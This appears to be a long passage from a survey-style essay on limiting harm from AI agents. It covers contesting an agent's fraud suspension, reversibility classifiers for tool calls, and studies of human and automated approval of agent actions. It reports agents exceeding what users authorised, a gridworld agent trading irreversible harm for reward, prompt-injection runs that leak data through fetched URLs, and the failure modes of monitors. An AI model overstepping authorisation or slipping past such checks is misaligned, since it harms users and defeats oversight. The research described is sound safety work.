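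Sarra distinguishes how a machine reached a result from why the result is justified. Even a perfect account of the model's calculations would show only how it reached the result. The reviewer must decide whether the evidence and the marketplace's rules justify a suspension, and can do that without trusting the agent's explanation. If a newspaper article explains the orders and a letter from the bank explains the new details, the suspension should end, whatever led the model to its result. Sarra also thinks nobody can decide in advance what the right explanation is, because what a person needs to know depends on what they dispute.

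The causes of a decision do matter when the marketplace wants to fix the agent. Stewart proposes letting affected people test a decision by changing the inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes. This does not require access to the model's internals, but it does require repeated runs, because an agent may not give the same answer each time. The marketplace could run the agent 20 times on the saved case and 20 more with the old bank details restored. If the agent flags the seller 18 times in the first set and three times in the second, the change in bank details strongly affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave.

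The test has to run in a sandbox with saved copies of what each tool returned. Otherwise, the agent might suspend the seller again or see information that has since changed. The marketplace also needs the same version of the model, which its supplier may have withdrawn. The result shows how the agent behaved in this case, but another detail might have mattered just as much.

### What a fraudster could learn

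If the marketplace tells people exactly what triggered a suspension, fraudsters can use that information to avoid the next one. A fraudster who learns that the agent reacts to ten orders in a day can stop at nine. Unlimited testing would be worse, because fraudsters could find every threshold by trial and error.

However, the seller doesn't need to know the thresholds. The notice above gives facts about the seller's own account, which a real fraudster already knows, and leaves out how the agent weighs them. The notice still helps a fraudster somewhat by revealing which facts drew attention, but an innocent seller can't answer an accusation without those facts.

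Some evidence has to stay secret, such as the identity of a buyer who reported the seller. But the seller has no real hearing if secret evidence decides the case and neither the seller nor anyone independent can examine it. Alfrink and colleagues report Bayamlıoğlu's suggestion that trusted third parties could inspect material the organisation cannot disclose. Similarly, Stewart would allow testing in high-risk areas only through licensed representatives. The marketplace could show the buyer's report to an independent reviewer and give the seller a summary with the identifying details removed.

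Sellers may also have information to protect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes ways to certify a claim without revealing the details behind it, such as confirming that someone has enough money without disclosing their balance. In the same way, a bank could confirm that the seller's old and new accounts belong to one person, so the seller would not have to send statements.

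### Long chains of agents

Suppose the marketplace's agent asks another company's agent to score the seller, then reports the seller to the fraud list. A second marketplace's agent reads the report and closes the seller's account there. When the seller complains, the first marketplace blames the score, the scoring company says it only gave advice, and the second marketplace says it relied on the list.

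*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law on human agents covers three parties: the principal who gives the authority, the agent who acts, and the third party who deals with the agent. In effect, the agent drops out, and the principal and the third party have a relationship with each other. If a principal could keep the profits from an agent's deals and disown the harm, third parties would have no reason to trust the agent. Courts may or may not treat AI agents this way, but operators can adopt the same rule in their contracts and complaints procedures.

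The first marketplace would then be responsible for the suspension and the report, even if it relied on a bad score, and could recover its costs from the scoring company. The second marketplace would be responsible for closing the seller's account with it, because its agent acted on the report. The seller would never have to work out which model made the mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly place part of the responsibility on whoever configured the agent, since that person or company decided what others could see, stop or undo.

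For this to work, each agent has to pass on the action number and the responsible operator's name with its request. The first marketplace can then send a correction along the same route, and the second can tell the seller where the accusation came from. A company that receives a request without a named operator could refuse to take serious action on it.

Companies can agree in advance how to settle some disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agreements between organisations name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but notes that these measures work "only at human speed". Agents could pass a false report through five companies in a minute, while a person might need a week to correct it. The fraud list could narrow that gap by requiring members to wait a day before closing an account based on someone else's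 report, and to notify the seller when the wait begins.

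## Can software tell in advance that an action is irreversible?

All four ways of protecting people from an agent's mistakes treat some actions differently from others. An approval rule has to identify the actions a person should see. A staged commit holds back messages that nobody can take back but may let refundable bookings through. A service that delays risky requests must recognise them, and an appeals team needs to know which effects to stop while it reviews a case. If the marketplace's software treats the fraud report as an ordinary database entry, the agent will send the report without approval or delay. Atomix, for example, reliably held back unwanted emails only when the email tool had the right label.

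The extremes are easy to classify. Reading an order changes nothing, and nobody can recall an email that a stranger has read. Deletions, cancellations and changes to settings are harder to classify, because whether they can be reversed depends on the circumstances.

### A box in a corner

Some early work used agents that learn by trial and error. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small puzzles, one of which tests for irreversible side effects. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal, and a box blocks the direct route. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could still push it back.

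The puzzle also has a score hidden from the agent, which deducts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) states that the short route earns 45 visible points and the longer one 43, but the short route's hidden score is 35. An agent that maximises the visible score will therefore trap the box to gain 2 points. Leike and colleagues suggested that agents might learn which of their actions are reversible and lose points for taking irreversible ones.

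The 2026 paper reuses the puzzle to test whether an agent can discover the hidden penalty from experience, and adds office versions such as a database migration. Learning by trial and error is harmless on a grid that resets after every attempt, but a marketplace that sent false fraud reports to find out whether they were permanent would harm innocent sellers.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that needs no list of forbidden outcomes. It measures how much an action reduces what the agent could still bring about:

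*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the state after the action, and *s*′ is the baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to a state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. The sum covers every state *x* in the set *S*, and dividing by |*S*|, the number of states, gives an average. The agent's reward for each step is its usual reward minus a multiple of *d*.

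Suppose a puzzle has 20 states, and the agent can still reach all of them, in any number of steps, if it leaves the box alone. If pushing the box sideways puts 2 states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 2/20, or 0.1. If pushing it into the corner puts 12 out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both pushes the maximum penalty, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. It also penalises breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred.

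The penalty also depends on the baseline used for comparison. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the current state with the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. An office agent with the same penalty might stop customers from closing their accounts. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent that had earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt put it back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Agents avoided both problems when the penalty compared the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that step.

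The formula requires a list of every possible state and a way to work out which states lead to which others. Software can do this for a small grid, but no marketplace has such a list.

### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) replaced the list with recordings of past behaviour. The software picks two moments from a recording and shuffles them, and a neural network predicts which came first. Ferret (2021) explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* with a glass and a rubber ball. When someone drops a glass, the intact glass always comes before the broken one, so the network can predict the order with high confidence. A ball bounces back, so "ball in the air" comes before "ball on the floor" only about half the time. The software treats a change as irreversible if the network's confidence in the order is above a chosen threshold.

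An agent can use this estimate as a penalty or as a filter that rejects an action and makes the agent choose again. The team tested the filter on Cartpole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and limited each run to 50,000 steps. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps. An agent that chose its moves at random but used the filter, with a threshold of 0.4, lasted all 50,000.

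Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, was harder. Only about 1% of its actions are irreversible, so the network has few examples to learn from. About half the levels also require at least one irreversible push, so a filter that banned every such push would make those levels impossible. With a penalty for irreversible actions instead of a ban, the agent solved nearly every level.

The estimates can only reflect what the logs contain. If a company's logs contain no case of someone restoring a deleted file, deletion will look irreversible even if the backups work. A public post that an agent later took down will look reversible, because the logs don't show who read it while it was up.

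### The reversibility ratio

Agents built on language models act through named tools, so developers can label each tool in advance. Besides reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, Zhai and colleagues have a fourth class, "idempotent", for actions such as reading a file that leave the world unchanged. They then define a task's reversibility ratio:

*ρ* = (tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (all tools available for the task)

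Say the marketplace's agent has eight tools. It can read orders, read sellers' histories, suspend accounts, hold payouts, cancel orders, refund buyers, send emails and file fraud reports. If the first four are idempotent or reversible, *ρ* is 4/8, or 0.5.

To test whether the ratio matters, Zhai and colleagues had users change their instructions partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event. The agent kept its earlier work, undid whatever conflicted with the new instructions and continued. Its results scored 3.70 out of 5 when *ρ* was 1, 3.06 at 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Whether the agent had any tools it couldn't exactly reverse therefore mattered much more than how many it had. However, the benchmark supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether software could work them out.

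### Searching for a way back

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), software looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes that action. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five kinds of entry. The table applies these five kinds to the marketplace.

| Kind of entry | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | Suspending an account | *w* |
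| The action is reversible while a condition holds | Holding a payout, until the seller's bank details expire | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates at a known loss | Cancelling an order that the buyer can place again | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | Redeeming a single-use voucher | 0 |
| The action reaches someone outside | Sending an email | 0 |

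The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the author's confidence in the entry. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backward from the last, looking for an entry that reverses each call and checking any conditions against the current database. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses it if that score is below 0.80.

Suppose suspending an account scores 1, and cancelling an order has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, for a score of 0.855. POLAR would allow the two together. Adding an email to the buyer brings the combined score to 0, so POLAR would refuse all three. An operator can see which step caused the refusal. But the score depends on the author's entries, and if the author forgets that cancelling an order also emails the buyer, POLAR may approve the cancellation.

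Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and on shop tasks one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The refusals help explain this. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 910 because it found no way to undo the call and 833 because the call would affect someone outside. In the shop, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for even though they are irreversible.

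POLAR's search may not have caused the gains. In one airline test, the team removed every kind of entry except exact inverses. The airline had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The task scores also don't measure harm, and nobody checked how many of the blocked calls would have caused any.

### Five classes and a default for unknown tools

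The Reversibility Classes of Waghmare and Sufi, published in November 2026, use a record for each tool instead of a search. People write the records with AI assistance, and ordinary software looks up the class when the agent calls a tool.

| Class | What can be done afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its operator can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
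| R2, compensable | A known further action leaves an acceptable difference at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible | Never act without authorisation |

A tool starts in the class of its most serious possible effect. Rules about the call's arguments, the details the agent fills in, can then lower the class. A tool that edits files might drop to R0 when the agent asks only for a preview. The rules have to describe a specific safe form, because a call with no alarming words can still be unsafe. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. If an argument is missing or no rule fits, the tool stays in its original class.

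Any call the software doesn't recognise goes into R4. An unlabelled tool for deleting customer records therefore needs approval, but so does an unlabelled tool for checking the weather. Operators can lower a call's class if they record a reason, unless the call discloses information. They can also treat a private file edit as restorable if the harness confirms that it saved a copy first.

### How far the labels agree

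Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 (21%) in R4. They labelled only 31 as restorable and 18 as compensable.

MCP lets a tool's developer add annotations, which are hints that the tool only reads, may destroy data, or deals with the outside world. Under the standard, annotations count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. They also can't indicate whether an action's effects can be compensated for afterwards, so a refundable booking and a public post may carry the same annotations.

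Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The class based on the hints differed from the registry's for 118 tools, and was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. For 20 tools, an operator relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required. The registry put 10 of these 20 in R4, although their hints marked them as read-only. For another 41 tools, the hints would have added an approval.

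These differences don't show which labels were right. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, choosing the same class as the registry for 75, a higher one for 67 and a lower one for 6. The sample deliberately included every tool from the two small middle classes, so the 51% match understates agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size gives agreement of about 74%.

Sufi agreed with the registry on most tools in the two extreme classes (28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4), but on only 1 of the 31 classed as restorable. An agent may make changes with restorable tools without asking, so wrongly putting a tool in that class removes a safeguard. The comparison isn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

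The software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks can't show whether the rules are correct, only that the software follows them. A separate test found that one rule was wrong. The registry listed making a Git commit as restorable, but when the agent committed partway through a merge, the documented undo lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

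### Replaying attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some runs, outside content contained an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. They counted how many of those 29 actions different policies would have paused for approval, and how many times each policy would have paused 1,209 ordinary runs.

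| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approvals requested in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes, with a record of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The software caught eleven more attack actions with only nine more approvals, but all eleven depend on how it classifies web page fetches. An agent can leak a password by including it in the address it requests, so the software moves a fetch to R4 if the agent has already read other data, unless the operator has approved the destination. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions caught fell back to 18. The result is therefore good evidence for the rule about fetching, but much weaker evidence for the five classes.

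The policy would also have asked for approval on more than one in five of the 8,761 calls in the ordinary runs. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

No agent paused in this test and nobody approved or refused anything, so the test can't show how much harm the policy would prevent or how many tasks would still succeed. It covers one model. The researchers also had to label the 106 tools in the recordings separately, because they differed from those in the registry.

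### A share of tools and a share of calls

The registry puts 21% of tools in its top class, but agents seem to take irreversible actions far less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The calls came from businesses and developers using Anthropic's models through its public API.

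The registry counts each tool once, while Anthropic counted every use. If an agent called a file-reading tool 200 times and a publishing tool once, half of its tools would be irreversible, but only about 0.5% of its calls would be. Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference when they claim that an agent taking *n* steps should expect at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* actions that it can't exactly reverse. For the marketplace's agent, that would mean at least 500 in every 1,000 calls. The claim holds only if irreversible tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its tools, and most agents probably spend much of their time reading.

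The 0.8% figure is rough. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Some calls may have been tests with no real effect. Sampling by call gives extra weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and an agent that answers customers' emails could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

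Even when few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. At a rate of 0.8%, if irreversible calls were spread evenly and each task took 50 calls, about a third of tasks would include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

Irreversible calls can also cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its calls wrong, a reversible mistake costs 1 dollar to fix, and an irreversible one costs 10,000 dollars. If 8 out of 1,000 calls are irreversible, the expected loss is 800 dollars from those 8 and about 10 dollars from the other 992, so fewer than 1% of the calls cause about 99% of the loss.

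Rare actions are hard to detect without raising many false alarms. Imagine a classifier that catches 95% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million calls, it would catch 7,600 of the 8,000 irreversible ones and miss 400. It would also flag 19,840 reversible calls, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be false.

Accurate warnings matter more as people stop approving each step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Interrupting works well during a long series of file edits, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

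### Context, sequences and other people

Software often can't classify a command from its text alone. Cursor gives the example of "python script.py", which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. Its classifier can open the file and search the workspace before deciding. But some of the relevant facts may be outside the workspace. For example, the same delete command can be reversible on Monday and irreversible on Tuesday if the backup failed overnight.

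Labels for single calls also miss harm that builds up over several calls. Software can catch some leaks by tracking what the agent has read, but it is harder to write a rule for every harmless-looking sequence, such as the 1,000 small refunds based on one misread policy.

Saving a copy beforehand can reduce the number of approvals needed, but it may also remove a useful check. Waghmare and Sufi simulated backups for 15 recorded additions to files, and every file could be restored exactly. The backups removed only 1 approval from the ordinary runs but 14 from the runs with an attacker's instructions. Restoring the files would not have reversed anything someone did after reading them.

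Other people's reactions are the hardest to predict. A moved meeting is easy to move back in the calendar, but someone who received the invitation may already have booked a train. Waghmare and Sufi classify such changes by whether the calendar entry can be restored, and ignore incidental notifications. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted the notifications might choose a higher class.

Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. A fraud report, for example, may be reversible only until another marketplace reads it. An accurate label would have to show whether the action is reversible at first and how long it is likely to stay that way.

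### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would compare the software's predictions with what people could recover. Researchers could take real tool calls from many kinds of work and run each on a realistic copy of the system. Someone with the operator's usual authority would then try to undo the call an hour, a day and a week later, while other people kept using the copy. A recovery would count as exact only if it removed the call's effects and preserved everyone else's later work.

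A copy of a system can't show how a customer would react to an accusation. To check the software's labels for emails, reports and payments, several independent raters would have to trace what happened in real cases. They would have to use the same definition of an outside effect and work without seeing the labels.

The sample would need to be large. If the software recognised all of 300 irreversible calls, researchers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% irreversible calls, finding 300 would take a random sample of about 37,500 calls. Researchers should also report how harmful each miss would be, because missing one call that publishes a customer database could matter more than missing 50 that send unnecessary emails.

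Even accurate labels might not reduce harm in practice, so the second part would be a live trial. Waghmare and Sufi call for trials that measure completed tasks, approvals and harm. Operators could randomly assign similar tasks to the classifier, to a rule requiring approval before every change, or to a ban on all outside effects. The ban is an important comparison because, in its airline test, POLAR did no better than refusing nearly everything. The classifier would be worth using if agents completed more tasks than under the ban and caused less lasting loss than under the approval rule for the same number of approvals.

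## Do people asked to confirm catch harmful actions?

Even perfect labels for irreversible actions help only if the person asked to confirm an action judges it well. The largest test so far suggests that people seldom do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

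The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automated approval system, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also compared auto mode and the testers case by case. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both caught 137 and both missed 110, so adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Testers were a poor backup for auto mode's mistakes, catching only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

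The study's design could have made the 13.6% too high or too low. Testers weren't working on their own systems, so a wrong approval wouldn't have harmed them, and developers guarding their own data may check more carefully. But Anthropic chose plainly dangerous commands, and people probably miss subtler ones more often. The fall during sessions is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command late, or whether its timing was random. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would produce some of the fall even if nobody tired.

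The article also gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets some actions through unchecked, including read-only tools and edits to files inside the project folder, which developers can review through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each one. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't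 sway its decision.

The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only local copies. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals, or ends the run if no user is present. The classifier never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

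In Anthropic's own tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Ambiguous requests are much harder for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the April 2026 version, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations requests. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic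 strengthened it.

Some harmful effects don't show in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later release of auto mode with another company's model as the classifier. A user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote some of the project's source code. A person reading the same prompt would have been no more likely to notice this. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the approver a short report of what changed. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record.

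### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

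This comparison covers real work, which the experiment did not, but flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and anyone who follows that advice uses manual approval for riskier work. The field data are therefore consistent with the experiment's result but add little evidence for it.

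### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Automatic approval also becomes more common as users gain experience.

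### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Users refuse 3% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with, even if they read it no more carefully than a single prompt. If a plan contains 16 separate choices and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

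People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring a different software library or wanting the steps in another order. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task can hold up work that is otherwise going well. The 39% does show that people engage with plans and use them to steer the agent, but Anthropic's figures don't measure whether people would notice a dangerous step in one.

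### What the prompt shows

Better prompts do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The final request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

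Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
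| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, but with 20 people per version, the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of 4. Stating the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two versions.

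Even with the barest prompt, people refused 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The volunteers probably stayed suspicious because half the requests they saw were malicious. Harmful requests are rare in real use. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, replacing the barest prompt with the fullest would stop about 31 more harmful actions in every 100,000 requests, but it would also block about 5,800 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile for fraud reports or database deletions, but hardly for every shell command.

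### Fewer questions and rules set in advance

Asking people to confirm less often would be enough only if fatigue were the whole problem. Ting Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

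One group was asked to approve each of the 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the questions from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about overreach, they approved two thirds of it.

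These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers, and in the first two groups they still completed at least 94% of the actions that the task required. But overreach isn't always harmful, and participants allowed some kinds more than others. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post that the user was travelling. People often reject actions they can see they don't want. They are less consistent about rules. Participants approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, but for which their rule only required a prompt.

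More specific permissions might make it easier to set rules in advance. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), people could let an agent search one folder, for instance, without giving it access to the whole computer. The 16 participants granted these narrow standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in an ordinary interface, and 15 preferred the new design. These results show that people will use narrower options, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the participants caught.

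### Checking the wrong thing

Attentive reviewers can still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's programming work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed much the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An operator therefore can't judge reviewers by how busy or confident they seem.

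Complete records can also be hard to review. Across three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). The same review describes interviews with 17 developers, who mostly spot-checked their agents' work and relied on rules of thumb.

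### Automation bias outside coding

People relied too heavily on automated systems before AI agents existed, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A systematic review of software that advises doctors found that wrong advice led to errors of commission, and that the effect depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much effort users put into checking it.

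The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an approval prompt also takes extra work, because the person has to find out what is wrong, whereas approving takes one click.

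However, people who know the subject and care about the result do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks suited to their work, and three others with a similar design found much weaker evidence of bias. This is the best reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to every reviewer. The marketplace's fraud analyst, who knows the business and has to answer for mistakes, is closer to those experts than to a paid tester working in someone else's code.

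Oversight also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied websites designed to manipulate visitors. Its 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing recordings of OpenAI's Operator that they could pause or skip. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

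Critics of oversight policies warn against assuming that human reviewers are effective. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, cites Green (2022) among researchers who doubt that human oversight is enough to control the risks of automated decisions. Levitina argues that European law requires human reviewers but does too little to ensure that they review well, and that organisations should keep measuring their performance. Otherwise, review could leave the people affected worse off. For example, the marketplace could tell an innocent seller that an employee had checked the fraud report when the employee had looked at it for only two seconds.

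*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent also degrades the skills that oversight requires. Among other remedies, it suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The fraud analyst could look at the seller's orders and history, write down "fraud" or "not fraud", and only then open the agent's report. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this kind of step has reduced over-reliance in studies of AI advice. The extra work is justified for a decision that could close someone's business, but not for a routine file edit.

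### Which confirmations are worth keeping

The evidence favours blocking plainly dangerous commands over asking users to confirm them. If the testers had been asked about the 937 commands that auto mode caught, and had answered as they did in the experiment, 800 would have gone ahead. A warning from the classifier might have made them more careful, but Yan's second group approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them. For the same reason, Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks is a weak point. It gives the decision back to the user just when the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier flags as unsafe. The prompt should at least list what the classifier has just blocked and why.

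People are more useful when asked what they meant or what they know. The classifier's typical mistake is to treat an action as approved when the user never agreed to it, and the user can settle that by answering a specific question, such as "Delete the branches on the shared server too?" A fraud analyst can supply facts about a seller that aren't in the order data. These prompts should show the exact action, the original instruction and the likely consequence. They should also be rare, although the evidence for that is weaker and comes mainly from the fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions.

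For actions above the confirmation threshold, asking a reviewer can be worthwhile even if the reviewer is poor at catching harmful ones. But to set that threshold for a given kind of action, an operator needs to know how often the reviewer catches harmful actions of that kind.

### Testing reviewers on their own work

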